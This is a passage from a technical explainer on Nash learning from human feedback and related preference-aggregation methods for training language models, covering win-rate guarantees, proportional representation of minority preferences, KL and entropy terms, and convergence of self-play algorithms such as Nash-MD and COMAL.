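| 51% against 49% | 10 | 51% | 99.95% | 90.9% |
| Three films and the musical | 2 | 51% | 78.5% | 66.7% |

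In the last row, the model recommends the musical about 34 percent of the time and each of the other films about 22 percent.

No method of choosing k responses can guarantee a win rate above k/(k+1) for every population. To prove this, Cai and Zheng consider m responses and a population in which all m! rankings are equally common. For any response outside the chosen k, at least 1/(k+1) of people prefer it to all of them. If m is much larger than k, there is some response that the method almost always leaves out, even if it coordinates the k responses instead of drawing them independently. Its guaranteed win rate is then at most k/(k+1) · (1 + 1/m).

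Small minorities need many samples. If a share w of people rank y first, the guarantee implies that the k samples include y with probability at least

1 − 1/(w(k+1)).

This is 81 percent for a group of 49 percent and ten samples, but for a group of 5 percent it is zero or less until k reaches 20. The result is also not proportional, because the formula for two responses approaches an even split as k grows, whatever the size of the majority.

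Cai and Zheng also describe a two-player version that gives the same guarantee and is easier to train. In it, the model draws k responses and its opponent draws one. With random tie-breaking, both players can use the same policy, so the developer needs to train only one, and in theory an existing algorithm converges to the solution. Cai and Zheng have not tested either version on language models.

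They also assume that the user, or a program acting for the user, reliably picks the best response. People may not want to read ten answers, and a program may choose the wrong one. If the program always chose the answer most people prefer, the minority would lose its answer at the selection step instead.

### One answer per conversation

A policy designed for several samples can be a poor choice if the user sees only one. With k = 10 and an 80 percent majority, the model gives y₁ 53 percent of the time. A random person who sees one response gets the one they prefer 52 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under NLHF. More generally, Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the k/(k+1) guarantee has a win rate of at least ℓ/(k+1) when it draws ℓ < k samples. With k = 10 and a single sample, this lower bound is only 9 percent.

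Defenders of NLHF can reply that a mixed policy can be fair even if each user sees only one answer. A model may answer the same prompt millions of times, so the probability of each response becomes the share of people who receive it. In the film cycle, every group gets its first, second and third choices equally often. Halpern and colleagues interpret the lottery's spread across a cycle as reflecting disagreement that majority preferences do not resolve.

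This is a good defence of the mixture in the film cycle, but repeated sampling cannot produce a response that has zero probability. The model never recommends the musical, although 49 percent of people like it best. Similarly, when there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives that response, even if 49 percent of people prefer another.

Fairness could also come from variety among prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with a 51 percent majority. Everyone gets the answer they prefer about 51 times if different people are in the minority each time, but if the same 49 percent always lose, they never get the answer they prefer. NLHF cannot correct this because it solves the game separately for each prompt and does not track who lost on the others.

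Users can sometimes avoid the problem by stating what they want. A prompt that asks for a musical has its own preference matrix, and most annotators would presumably prefer an answer that recommends a musical. This works less well when users ask for an opinion or an explanation and do not know which views the model leaves out.

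## Can any payoff make the output match the population's preferences?

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and 40 percent prefer y₂. A model could reflect this split exactly by giving y₁ 60 percent of the time and y₂ 40 percent. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. If the BTL model holds with scores r(y), the target policy is

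π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)),

where the sum runs over all responses z. In the example, the scores differ by log(60/40) = 0.405, and exp(0.405) = 1.5, which gives the odds of 60 to 40. If people's rankings follow the Luce model, π*(y) is also the share of people who rank y first.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always gives the majority's choice doesn't show the split. The researchers want the output to match the population's preferences only for prompts that ask for opinions or tastes, since a model should not give a wrong answer to a factual question as often as people believe it.

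In the 60/40 example, the raw and log-odds payoffs both return y₁ every time. Under the BTL model, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner unless the top scores tie. A Condorcet-consistent payoff gives that response all the probability, but an output that matches the population's preferences gives every response some. So none of the payoffs that passed the earlier tests can match those preferences.

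### A payoff that works only for two responses

A designer who gives up Condorcet consistency can match any split between two responses. One payoff that does so is

Ψ(t) = −(1−t)(2t−1)².

With a 60/40 split, the first player's payoff is 0 for a tie, −0.016 for a win and −0.024 for a loss, so it tries to match the opponent's response. If it gives y₁ with probability p, its expected payoff is −0.024(1−p) against y₁ and −0.016p against y₂. It maximizes its worst-case payoff by making these equal, which gives p = 0.6.

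This does not work for three responses. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ have Luce weights of 3, 2 and 1, the target probabilities are 50, 33 and 17 percent. The game instead gives y₂ 93.5 percent of the time and y₃ 6.5 percent of the time, and never gives y₁, the Condorcet winner.

### Why no payoff works for every number of responses

Shi and colleagues prove that this failure is general. They consider payoffs of the following form:

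- if both players give the same response, the first player earns a constant C;
- if they give different responses y and y', the first player earns f(π*(y)/π*(y')), where f is a smooth function;
- C and f do not depend on the target or on the number of responses n.

Under the BTL model, the ratio π*(y)/π*(y') equals P(y ≻ y')/P(y' ≻ y), so this form includes every smooth payoff function Ψ. By the theorem, no payoff of this form has the target as its only Nash solution for every possible target. The theorem requires a unique solution because a payoff matrix with identical entries would make every policy a solution, including the target.

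The proof begins with what uniqueness requires. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the target probabilities, all of them positive. If the opponent left some response unused at equilibrium, there would be too few conditions to determine all n probabilities, and the first player could change them slightly without losing anything. A unique solution must therefore earn the same average payoff against every response yⱼ:

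C·pⱼ + Σ pᵢ f(pᵢ/pⱼ) = the same number for every j,

where the sum leaves out i = j.

This must hold for every target, so it must still hold after a small change in the target. Take two opposing responses, y₁ and y₂, and move a little probability from y₄ to y₃. With at least five responses, all these probabilities can vary freely. The average payoffs against y₁ and y₂ must change by the same amount. Let h(x) = f(x) + x·f′(x), which is the derivative of x·f(x). Then

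h(p₃/p₁) − h(p₄/p₁) = h(p₃/p₂) − h(p₄/p₂).

Moving terms across shows that h(x/p₁) − h(x/p₂) has the same value for x = p₃ and x = p₄, and so for every x. The only continuous functions with this property are h(x) = A·log x + B. Integrating h and dividing by x gives

f(x) = A·log x + D + C₂/x

for some constants A, D and C₂. With this f, the average payoff against yⱼ is a number that does not depend on j, plus

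−A·log pⱼ + (C + (n−1)C₂ − D)·pⱼ.

Since this must be equal for all j whatever the target, A must be zero and D must equal C + (n−1)C₂. The payoff is therefore

f(x) = C + C₂(1/x + n − 1).

No payoff meets the conditions. If C₂ is not zero, C and f cannot both be independent of n. If C₂ is zero, every entry equals C, so every policy is a solution.

Shi and colleagues rule out the logarithm earlier in the proof by letting x approach zero. That step requires h to have a finite limit there, and the log-odds payoff has none. The final substitution rules out the logarithm without this requirement.

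The payoff for identical responses depends on n because it has to offset the total contribution from pairing each opposing response yⱼ with the n − 1 different responses. Each of those pairings adds C₂·pⱼ to the average.

### A payoff that needs to know n

If n is known, matching is possible. Setting C₂ = −1 and C = n − 1 gives a payoff of n − 1 for identical responses and −π*(y')/π*(y) for different ones. In the 60/40 example, the matrix is:

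| | Opponent gives y₁ | Opponent gives y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives y₁ | 1 | −2/3 |
| First player gives y₂ | −3/2 | 1 |

The target policy earns 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 3/2 = 0 against y₁ and −0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 1 = 0 against y₂. If the opponent gives y₁ 40 percent of the time and y₂ 60 percent, both of the first player's responses also earn 0, so this is an equilibrium. Any policy other than 60/40 earns less than 0 against one of the two responses, so the solution is unique.

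The next table shows what happens when the designer uses the wrong n. The example has three responses, with targets of 50, 33.3 and 16.7 percent.

| Value of n in the payoff | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.3% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| 3 (correct) | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 33.3% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the value is too large, identical responses become so valuable that people's preferences hardly affect the result. For a language model, n is enormous and unknown. OPT-1.3B, one of the models Xiao and colleagues train, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

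Shi and colleagues also give a payoff that does not contain n. It equals π*(y) + π*(y') for different responses and 2π*(y) − 1 for identical ones. But this payoff uses the target probabilities, and computing them requires a sum over all responses. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could make the output match the population's preferences.

### Adding entropy to the game

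The theorem applies to games whose outcome depends only on the payoff matrix, so a term that depends on the policy itself can avoid it. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), is zero for a pure policy and largest when all responses are equally likely. Suppose that the game uses the log-odds payoff and that each player also receives its own entropy as a bonus. Under the BTL model, the first player's total is then

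(average of r under π + entropy of π) − (average of r under π' + entropy of π').

The opponent's policy affects only the second bracket, so the first player simply maximises the first. A direct calculation gives

average of r under π + entropy of π = log Σ exp(r(z)) − KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the target π* is the only solution. In the two-response example, the model gives y₁ exactly 60 percent of the time, and the designer does not need to know n.

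*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves a more general version, where each player has a KL term of weight one instead of an entropy bonus. The solution is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)). This equals the target if the reference model gives all responses the same probability. If the reference model gives y₁ 90 percent of the time, the 60/40 split becomes 93/7.

The output matches the population's preferences only if the weight of the bonus suits the payoff. When 60 percent of people prefer y₁, the model gives y₁ 69 percent of the time with the log-odds payoff and a weight of 1/2, but only 52.5 percent of the time with the raw payoff and a weight of 1. With the raw payoff and a weight of 0.25, the output almost exactly matches this 60/40 split, but a 90/10 split becomes 83/17.

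Xiao and colleagues had already found the entropy bonus for RLHF. They asked which function R(π(y)), added to the score of each response, makes the target optimal. At the optimum, r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every response, and the target satisfies r(y) = log π(y) + constant. Together these give a differential equation whose solutions are

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The average of C₁ + C₂/π is the same for every policy, so only the −log π term has any effect. Its average is the policy's entropy.

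Preference matching depends on the bonus, but the bonus introduces an error for a developer who wants a policy that no other policy beats. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that such terms unavoidably bias the solution away from the equilibrium of the original game. They prove that an algorithm without these terms converges to that equilibrium, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

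### Paraphrases and meaningless text

The target depends on how many wordings each answer has. Suppose y₁ in the 60/40 example has ten equally popular wordings and y₂ has one. Each wording of y₁ has 1.5 times the weight of y₂, so the target gives y₁ a total of 15/16, or 94 percent, although 40 percent of people still prefer y₂. Exact copies do not cause this problem in a game with a balanced payoff and no bonus. To match opinions, a developer would first have to group the texts that express the same opinion.

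Meaningless texts cause a similar problem. If such a text scores 20 points lower than a good answer, the good answer is about 500 million times as likely. But if there are more than 500 million meaningless texts for each good answer, the target still gives most of the probability to nonsense. This happened when Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the entropy bonus. Its perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The difference was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 after standard RLHF.

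To fix this, they add a heavy penalty for text outside a set of meaningful responses, so that the policy matches preferences only within that set. They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution that the reward model implies. Compared with standard RLHF, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method therefore brings a model closer to its reward model, but the reward model may misrepresent people's preferences. The experiments used RLHF, so they do not test the entropy bonus in a game between two policies.

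### Estimating the size of each group

Another approach is to match the share of people who rank each response first, which does not require the BTL model. Pairwise preferences do not determine these shares, even when they fit the BTL model perfectly. With Luce weights of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 50, 33 and 17 percent, but the following population has the same pairwise preferences and shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent:

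| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 41.7% | y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| 8.3% | y₁, y₃, y₂ |
| 25% | y₂, y₁, y₃ |
| 10% | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| 15% | y₃, y₂, y₁ |

Kim and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so their share can be no larger than y's lowest pairwise preference, u(y). Their rule gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y). In the 60/40 example, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule matches the split exactly. The next table applies the rule to the two populations in which the raw payoff was far from proportional.

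| Population | Response | First choice of | Raw payoff | Rule of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/40/35/5 | y₁ | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| | y₂ | 40% | 67% | 43% |
| | y₃ | 40% | 11% | 38% |
| 100 voters | a | 48% | 2% | 48% |
| | b | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| | c | 49% | 94% | 49% |

The rule guarantees that each group's favourite gets at least 1/Σu of the group's share of the population, where Σu is the sum of the limits u for all responses. A developer can calculate this fraction from the comparisons. In the first population, the limits add up to 1.05, so every favourite gets at least 95 percent of its group's share. The guarantee weakens when many responses are popular enough to have high limits. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee more than 2/M of each group's share for every population.

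More detailed comparisons do not necessarily solve the problem. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers a stronger form of proportionality, which also protects larger groups whose members agree on a set of favourites but not on the best one. It proves that rankings of a few options at a time are not enough to check whether an outcome meets this standard.

The rule is also not Condorcet consistent, because no proportional method can be. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise between proportionality and Condorcet consistency by multiplying each u(y) by exp(β·u(y)). A larger β favours the response with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

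In a test on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, RLHF and NLHF won 78 and 77 percent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but each gave at least one group's favourite zero probability. With β = 0, the new rule won only 60 percent, but every group's favourite got at least 49 percent of its proportional share on average over 50 runs. That is well above the 10 percent that the 2/M limit allows any guarantee to promise for every population of this size.

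The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to name a favourite colour out of ten for 1,000 simulated people. The worst-served group's favourite got 9 percent of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimization, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86 to 62 percent. On ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the worst-served group's share rose from 38 to 50 percent when groups differed in their taste in style, but only from 13 to 14 percent when they differed in expertise. Kim and colleagues did not train a language model with NLHF.

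### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a separate reward model for each group and train the policy to maximise the lowest average score that any group receives, whatever the group's size, with the usual KL term. If one group gets 1 point from y₁ and 0 from y₂, and the other gets the reverse, the best policy without the KL term is 50/50, even if the groups make up 99 and 1 percent of the population.

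Kim and colleagues' rule works with anonymous comparisons, but MaxMin-RLHF needs each comparison linked to the person who made it. The developer sets how many groups to divide people into, and each group has its own reward model. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, refits each model on its own group, and repeats the two steps.

The method also has to compare scores between groups, but the preference data don't determine how. Adding 1 to all of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. The scores for y₁ and y₂ are then 1 and 0 for the first group and 1 and 2 for the second. The first group is now never better off than the second, so the best policy always gives y₁. The guarantee for the worst-off group is meaningful only if the developer has a good reason for the zero point and scale of each group's scores.

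In the main experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with conflicting preferences and trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model. By the fourth round, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group. They compared the result with ordinary RLHF for three pairs of groups, using training data for ordinary RLHF in which the majority outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1. The table shows win rates against the original model, judged by GPT-4 according to each group's preferences.

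| Pair of groups | MaxMin: majority | MaxMin: minority | RLHF: majority | RLHF: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The minority gains 10 to 15 percentage points, and the majority loses nothing. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, but the minority gains in all three tests. The simulated groups had clear and stable preferences, which makes them easier to separate than real users.

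### No agreed target for cycles

According to Shi and colleagues, it is an open problem which target is right when preferences do not fit the BTL model. An entropy bonus, like a KL term, makes the equilibrium unique, so the log-odds game with this bonus still gives a definite answer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies this answer as the quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

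*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proposes another procedure, which starts from a response x and draws the next response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) times the odds that people prefer y to x. It then repeats the step from y, and continues until the distribution of responses settles. When preferences are close to the BTL model, this procedure and the log-odds game with KL terms give nearly the same policy. Under the BTL model itself, with a uniform reference model, both reach the target exactly.

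The candidates disagree when preferences are farther from the BTL model. The next table applies them to the three films in the cycle and the musical, which loses to each of those three by 51 to 49. The entropy and Markov chain rows use a uniform reference model.

| Candidate | Each of the three films | Musical |
|---|---|---|
| First choices, original population | 17% | 49% |
| First choices, musical always second or third | 33% | 0% |
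| Rule of Kim and colleagues | 22% | 33% |
| Log-odds game with entropy bonus | 25% | 24% |
| Markov chain | 26% | 22% |
| Raw payoff, no bonus | 33% | 0% |

In the second row, 47 percent of each group rank the musical second and 53 percent rank it third, which produces the same pairwise preferences as the original population.

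## What is left of the guarantees when real models are trained?

The guarantees so far apply to the exact equilibrium of a game with known preferences. Developers who train language models usually add a KL term, use a preference model in place of people, and stop an approximate algorithm after a limited number of steps. Each of these can change the final policy.

### The KL term brings in the reference model

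With a KL term, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy π there, since the game treats them alike. To find it, hold the opponent at π. The first player then maximises the average of P(y ≻ π) minus a KL penalty, which is the RLHF problem with P(y ≻ π) in place of the score r(y). The RLHF solution carries over:

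π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Here π appears on both sides, because a response's performance depends on the policy it competes with. With two responses this dependence cancels, as in the earlier comparison of payoffs. If 60 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the odds of y₁ are the reference odds multiplied by exp(0.1/τ). The table gives the probability of y₁ for several weights. Its last column uses a 51 percent majority instead.

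| Weight τ | 60% majority, even reference | 60% majority, reference 9 to 1 against y₁ | 51% majority, reference 9 to 1 against y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 23% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 94% | 15% |
| 0.008 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 28% |

Without the KL term, y₁ would get 100 percent in every cell. Munos and colleagues trained their models with τ = 0.008. At that weight, a clear majority overrides the reference model on short answers, but a narrow majority does not.

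Long answers give the reference model more influence. A response's score lies between 0 and 1, so people's preferences can multiply its odds against another response by at most exp(1/τ), which is about 10⁵⁴ for τ = 0.008. But if each token of a 100-token answer is four times less likely under the reference model than the matching token of a rival answer, the whole answer is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. The trained model will then favour the rival even if everyone prefers the first answer.

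Smith consistency also fails at any fixed τ. In the example with the comedy, the thriller, the documentary and the musical, if the reference model recommends all four equally often, the trained policy recommends the musical 23 percent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 9 percent at τ = 0.008. The KL term does not protect the 49 percent who like the musical best, because the policy would never recommend it if the reference model never did. The KL term pulls the policy towards the reference model, unlike the entropy bonus, which pulls it towards equal probabilities.

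The original film cycle shows the same effect on a mixed solution. If the reference model recommends the comedy 80 percent of the time and the other two films 10 percent each, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is 63 percent comedy, 7 percent thriller and 30 percent documentary. The documentary beats this mixture 59 percent of the time. At τ = 0.008, the equilibrium is 34 percent comedy, 30 percent thriller and 36 percent documentary, which is close to equal thirds.

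A weaker form of the guarantee survives. At equilibrium, the first player's payoff including the KL terms is at least 1/2 against every opponent π'. Leaving out the first player's own penalty gives

P(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

With τ = 0.008, an opponent at a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model can win at most 58 percent of comparisons. If the opponent always gives the same 100-token text, and the reference model assigns each token probability 1/2, the divergence is 69. The upper bound on the opponent's win rate is then above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

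### A judge that favours the first response

The theory also assumes a balanced preference model, which the design used by Munos and colleagues does not guarantee.

Suppose 52 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and the judge adds 0.05 to the share of whichever response comes first. It outputs 0.57 for y₁ against y₂ and 0.53 for y₂ against y₁. If the developer fixes identical responses at 0.5, solving 0.5p + 0.53(1−p) = 0.57p + 0.5(1−p) gives y₁ a probability p of only 30 percent, much as in the earlier example, which used a smaller bonus.

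The training procedure can change this number. Suppose a program trains one policy against itself and always gives the first position to the response it is training. The policy stops changing when both responses score equally against it. If p is the probability of y₁, this happens when 0.5p + 0.57(1−p) = 0.53p + 0.5(1−p), so the policy gives y₁ 70 percent of the time. That is better than 30 percent but short of the 100 percent that Condorcet consistency requires.

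The example exaggerates the danger for long answers. The harm comes only from treating identical responses differently from other pairs, and two samples from a language model are seldom identical. If each answer has three or more equally likely wordings, the solution is again to always give y₁, because the opponent then repeats the first player's exact wording at most a third of the time and the bonus applies to the other comparisons.

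Averaging the two orders removes a constant bonus, as in the earlier example. Choosing the order at random for each comparison gives the same result on average with half the queries, but adds noise. Neither method removes a bonus that depends on the response. Suppose the judge would prefer y₁ with probability 0.52 without any bonus, but adds 0.02 to y₁'s probability when y₁ comes first and 0.08 to y₂'s when y₂ does. The average preference for y₁ is then (0.54 + 1 − 0.56)/2 = 0.49. The averaged probabilities for the two responses sum to 1, but the majority has wrongly switched from y₁ to y₂.

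In Jha's tests, language models used as judges often reversed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. The reversal rate doesn't show how much of this effect is a constant bonus for position, and therefore how much averaging over both orders would help.

### Why self-play circles a mixed equilibrium

Even with a perfect judge and no KL term, a training algorithm still has to find the equilibrium. The simplest approach is self-play, in which the model competes with its current version and gives more probability to responses that do well:

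π_new(y) is proportional to π_old(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_old)),

where η is the step size. In the film cycle, a model that mostly recommends the comedy finds that the documentary wins. It shifts to the documentary, then to the thriller, which beats the documentary, and then back to the comedy.

This circling gets wider over time. Let Z be the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, which is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_old)) under the old policy. Taking logarithms and adding over the three films gives

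log(new p₁p₂p₃) = log(old p₁p₂p₃) + η · (sum of the three scores) − 3 log Z.

The three scores always add up to 3/2, because one film's gain in a contest is the other's loss. The old policy's average score against itself is 1/2. The exponential function curves upwards, so log Z is larger than η/2 unless all three films score the same. The product p₁p₂p₃ therefore falls at every step. This product is largest at the equilibrium, where each film has probability 1/3, so the model moves away from the equilibrium and towards nearly pure policies.

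The average of all the policies along the way does approach the equilibrium. For any response y, adding up the updates over T steps gives

log π_T+1(y) = log π₁(y) + η · (sum of y's scores) − (sum of the log Z terms).

The left side is at most zero, and a standard inequality by Hoeffding says that each log Z is at most η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging shows that y's average win rate against the T policies is at most

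1/2 + η/8 + log(1/π₁(y))/(ηT).

With a small η and a large T, no response beats the average by much, but for a language model T may have to be very large. If the starting model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of 1/2, it takes about 14,000 exact updates to guarantee that this text wins at most 55 percent of comparisons with the average.

The average is also awkward to use, because the developer has to store every past version of the network and pick one at random for each answer. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 versions take about 16 terabytes. Averaging the versions' weights into a single network takes less storage, but that network does not in general give the average of the original probabilities.

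### Making the final policy converge

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy converges. At each step the model competes with a blend of itself and the reference model, proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ), and the update also starts from this blend. The constant pull towards the reference model damps the circling. They prove that each step multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ and adds an error of at most 2η².

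With step sizes that shrink over time, Nash-MD's divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). For τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the length of the reported training runs, this bound is 12.5. That is too loose to show that a model is near the equilibrium, though the real distance may be much smaller. Nash-MD also converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL term, so the reference model still influences the result.

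Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, remove this influence by moving the reference model. Their algorithm solves the game with a KL term, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. To see why this works, let π_Nash be an equilibrium of the game without a KL term, and let π be the solution of one round. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula gives

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = P(y ≻ π)/τ − log Z.

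Averaging both sides over π_Nash, then over π, and subtracting the two results gives

KL(π_Nash ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_Nash ‖ π) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (P(π_Nash ≻ π) − 1/2)/τ.

No policy beats π_Nash, so the right side cannot be negative. Whatever τ is, every round brings the policy closer to π_Nash or leaves it where it was. The important difference from self-play is that the scores come from competing with the new policy instead of the old one. In the film cycle, the product p₁p₂p₃ rises each round instead of falling.

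In the 60/40 example, each round at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of y₁ by 2.7. If the reference model gives y₁ a probability of 10 percent, the next five rounds raise it to 23, 45, 69, 86 and 94 percent.

The full convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this assumption fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, or any response like the musical that the equilibrium leaves out. The identity above holds without this assumption, and it implies that a Condorcet winner's probability rises every round and approaches 1.

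Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested several algorithms on three responses that beat one another in a cycle, with majorities of 90, 90 and 80 percent. At equilibrium, the responses have probabilities of 36, 27 and 36 percent. Each algorithm started from probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent.

- Repeated rounds of direct preference optimization jumped between nearly pure policies.
- Repeated rounds of IPO, the method by Azar and colleagues that uses the raw payoff, circled away from the equilibrium. So did SPPO, another self-play method.
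- INPO, which solves the game with a KL term and a fixed reference model, settled on a different mixture. The equilibrium formula puts it at about 27.5, 28 and 44.5 percent, a mixture that the best single response beats with 53 percent.
- COMAL reached the equilibrium almost exactly within 5,000 steps.

Two other families of methods make the latest policy converge without a KL term. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the scores against the trial policy, and then uses those scores to take the real step from the original policy. This doubles the sampling and training in each step. An optimistic method avoids the extra work by forecasting the next scores as twice the current scores minus the previous ones. According to Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, several groups studied such methods for language models in 2025.

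Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which resembles one part of COMAL. The training maximised a reward, so it was not NLHF, but a developer could make it NLHF by using each response's win rate against the other sampled responses as the reward.

### Win rates on language models

Munos and colleagues trained a T5X-L model to summarise Reddit posts, using a preference model fitted to 92,820 human comparisons. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the summaries. The next table shows how often the model trained on each version of the game beat their RLHF model. "Blend" is the reference model's share in the opponent.

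| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| The current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend of 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend of 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Blend of 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend of 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Blend of 0.75 | 28.4% |
| The fixed reference model | 14.8% |

The version with a blend of 0.125 beat each of the 13 other models in the comparison, so it is the Condorcet winner. The other results contain a cycle in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a model with averaged weights, and that model beat RLHF. All three majorities are about 51 percent with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the cycle may be due to chance. Munos and colleagues present these experiments as a demonstration and not as proof that NLHF is better, partly because their reward model and preference model differ in quality.

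COMAL's tests used two larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The judge, an average of two BTL reward models, both supplied the training labels and decided the final comparisons.

| COMAL against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
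| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The Qwen results are the fairer comparison because every method used the same penalty setting. On Llama, COMAL used a weak penalty for the first 6 of its 18 iterations and a strong one afterwards, while each baseline kept one setting throughout.

These results do not show that COMAL can find a mixed equilibrium in a language model, because this judge cannot produce a majority cycle. Let d₁ and d₂ be the leads of y over y' under the two reward models. The judge favours y if σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1. Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is the same as d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. The response with the highest total score is therefore the Condorcet winner, and RLHF could aim for it by maximising that total. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues show that weights of 60 and 40 percent can produce a cycle, but their experiments use equal weights.

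The win rates also don't test the equilibrium's main guarantee, that no policy beats it more than half the time. COMAL beat the models in the table, but testing the guarantee would require training a new opponent specifically to beat COMAL. With GPT-4 as an outside judge, COMAL's lead over the other game-based methods was small or absent. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its Llama version scored 53.5 percent, compared with 51.6 for INPO, while its Qwen version scored 42.2, compared with 42.9 for iterative IPO. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, iterative IPO scored higher than COMAL with both models.

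A smaller experiment with Qwen2-1.5B used a judge that takes both responses as input together, so its preferences could form cycles. COMAL's best version beat INPO's best version only 51.3 percent of the time. COMAL's final version beat INPO's final version 56.8 percent of the time, because INPO got worse late in training. In this experiment, COMAL's practical benefit was mostly more stable training.

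Multiplayer Nash preference optimization, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds more players to the game, and each earns its average win rate against all the others. Cai and Zheng point out that the ordinary NLHF policy is already an equilibrium of this game. If every opponent uses that policy, the average win rate against them equals the win rate against one of them, so no player gains by switching. Wu and colleagues report better results than NLHF when the opponents are different models, but that game no longer treats all players alike, and the NLHF theorems don't describe its solution.

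### Letting one player move second

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the order of play. One player, the Leader, gives a response. The other, the Follower, sees it and tries to give a better one. Without KL terms, the Follower always gives the response that does best against the Leader's. The Leader therefore picks the y with the highest worst-case share,

max over y of min over y' of P(y ≻ y').

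The Leader has no reason to randomise, because the Follower sees the response itself, not just the probabilities. In the film cycle with groups of 34, 33 and 33 percent, the Leader always recommends the comedy, because 34 percent of people prefer it to the documentary, the film that beats it. Each of the other two films gets only 33 percent against the film that beats it.

This rule returns a Condorcet winner when there is one, but it is not Smith consistent. If we add the musical, its worst result is 49 percent, while each other film's is 33 percent. The Leader therefore always recommends the musical, as the loss-only payoff does, even though the musical loses to every other film.

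The Follower can make up for this if users are willing to ask again. In the cycle with three equal groups, suppose a user likes the comedy best. Two independent samples from the NLHF mixture include the comedy 56 percent of the time, and three samples include it 70 percent of the time. If the Leader answers first and the Follower then responds to each previous answer, two answers include the comedy 67 percent of the time and three always do, because the Follower moves to the next film in the cycle each time. With the musical added, four answers cover all four films.

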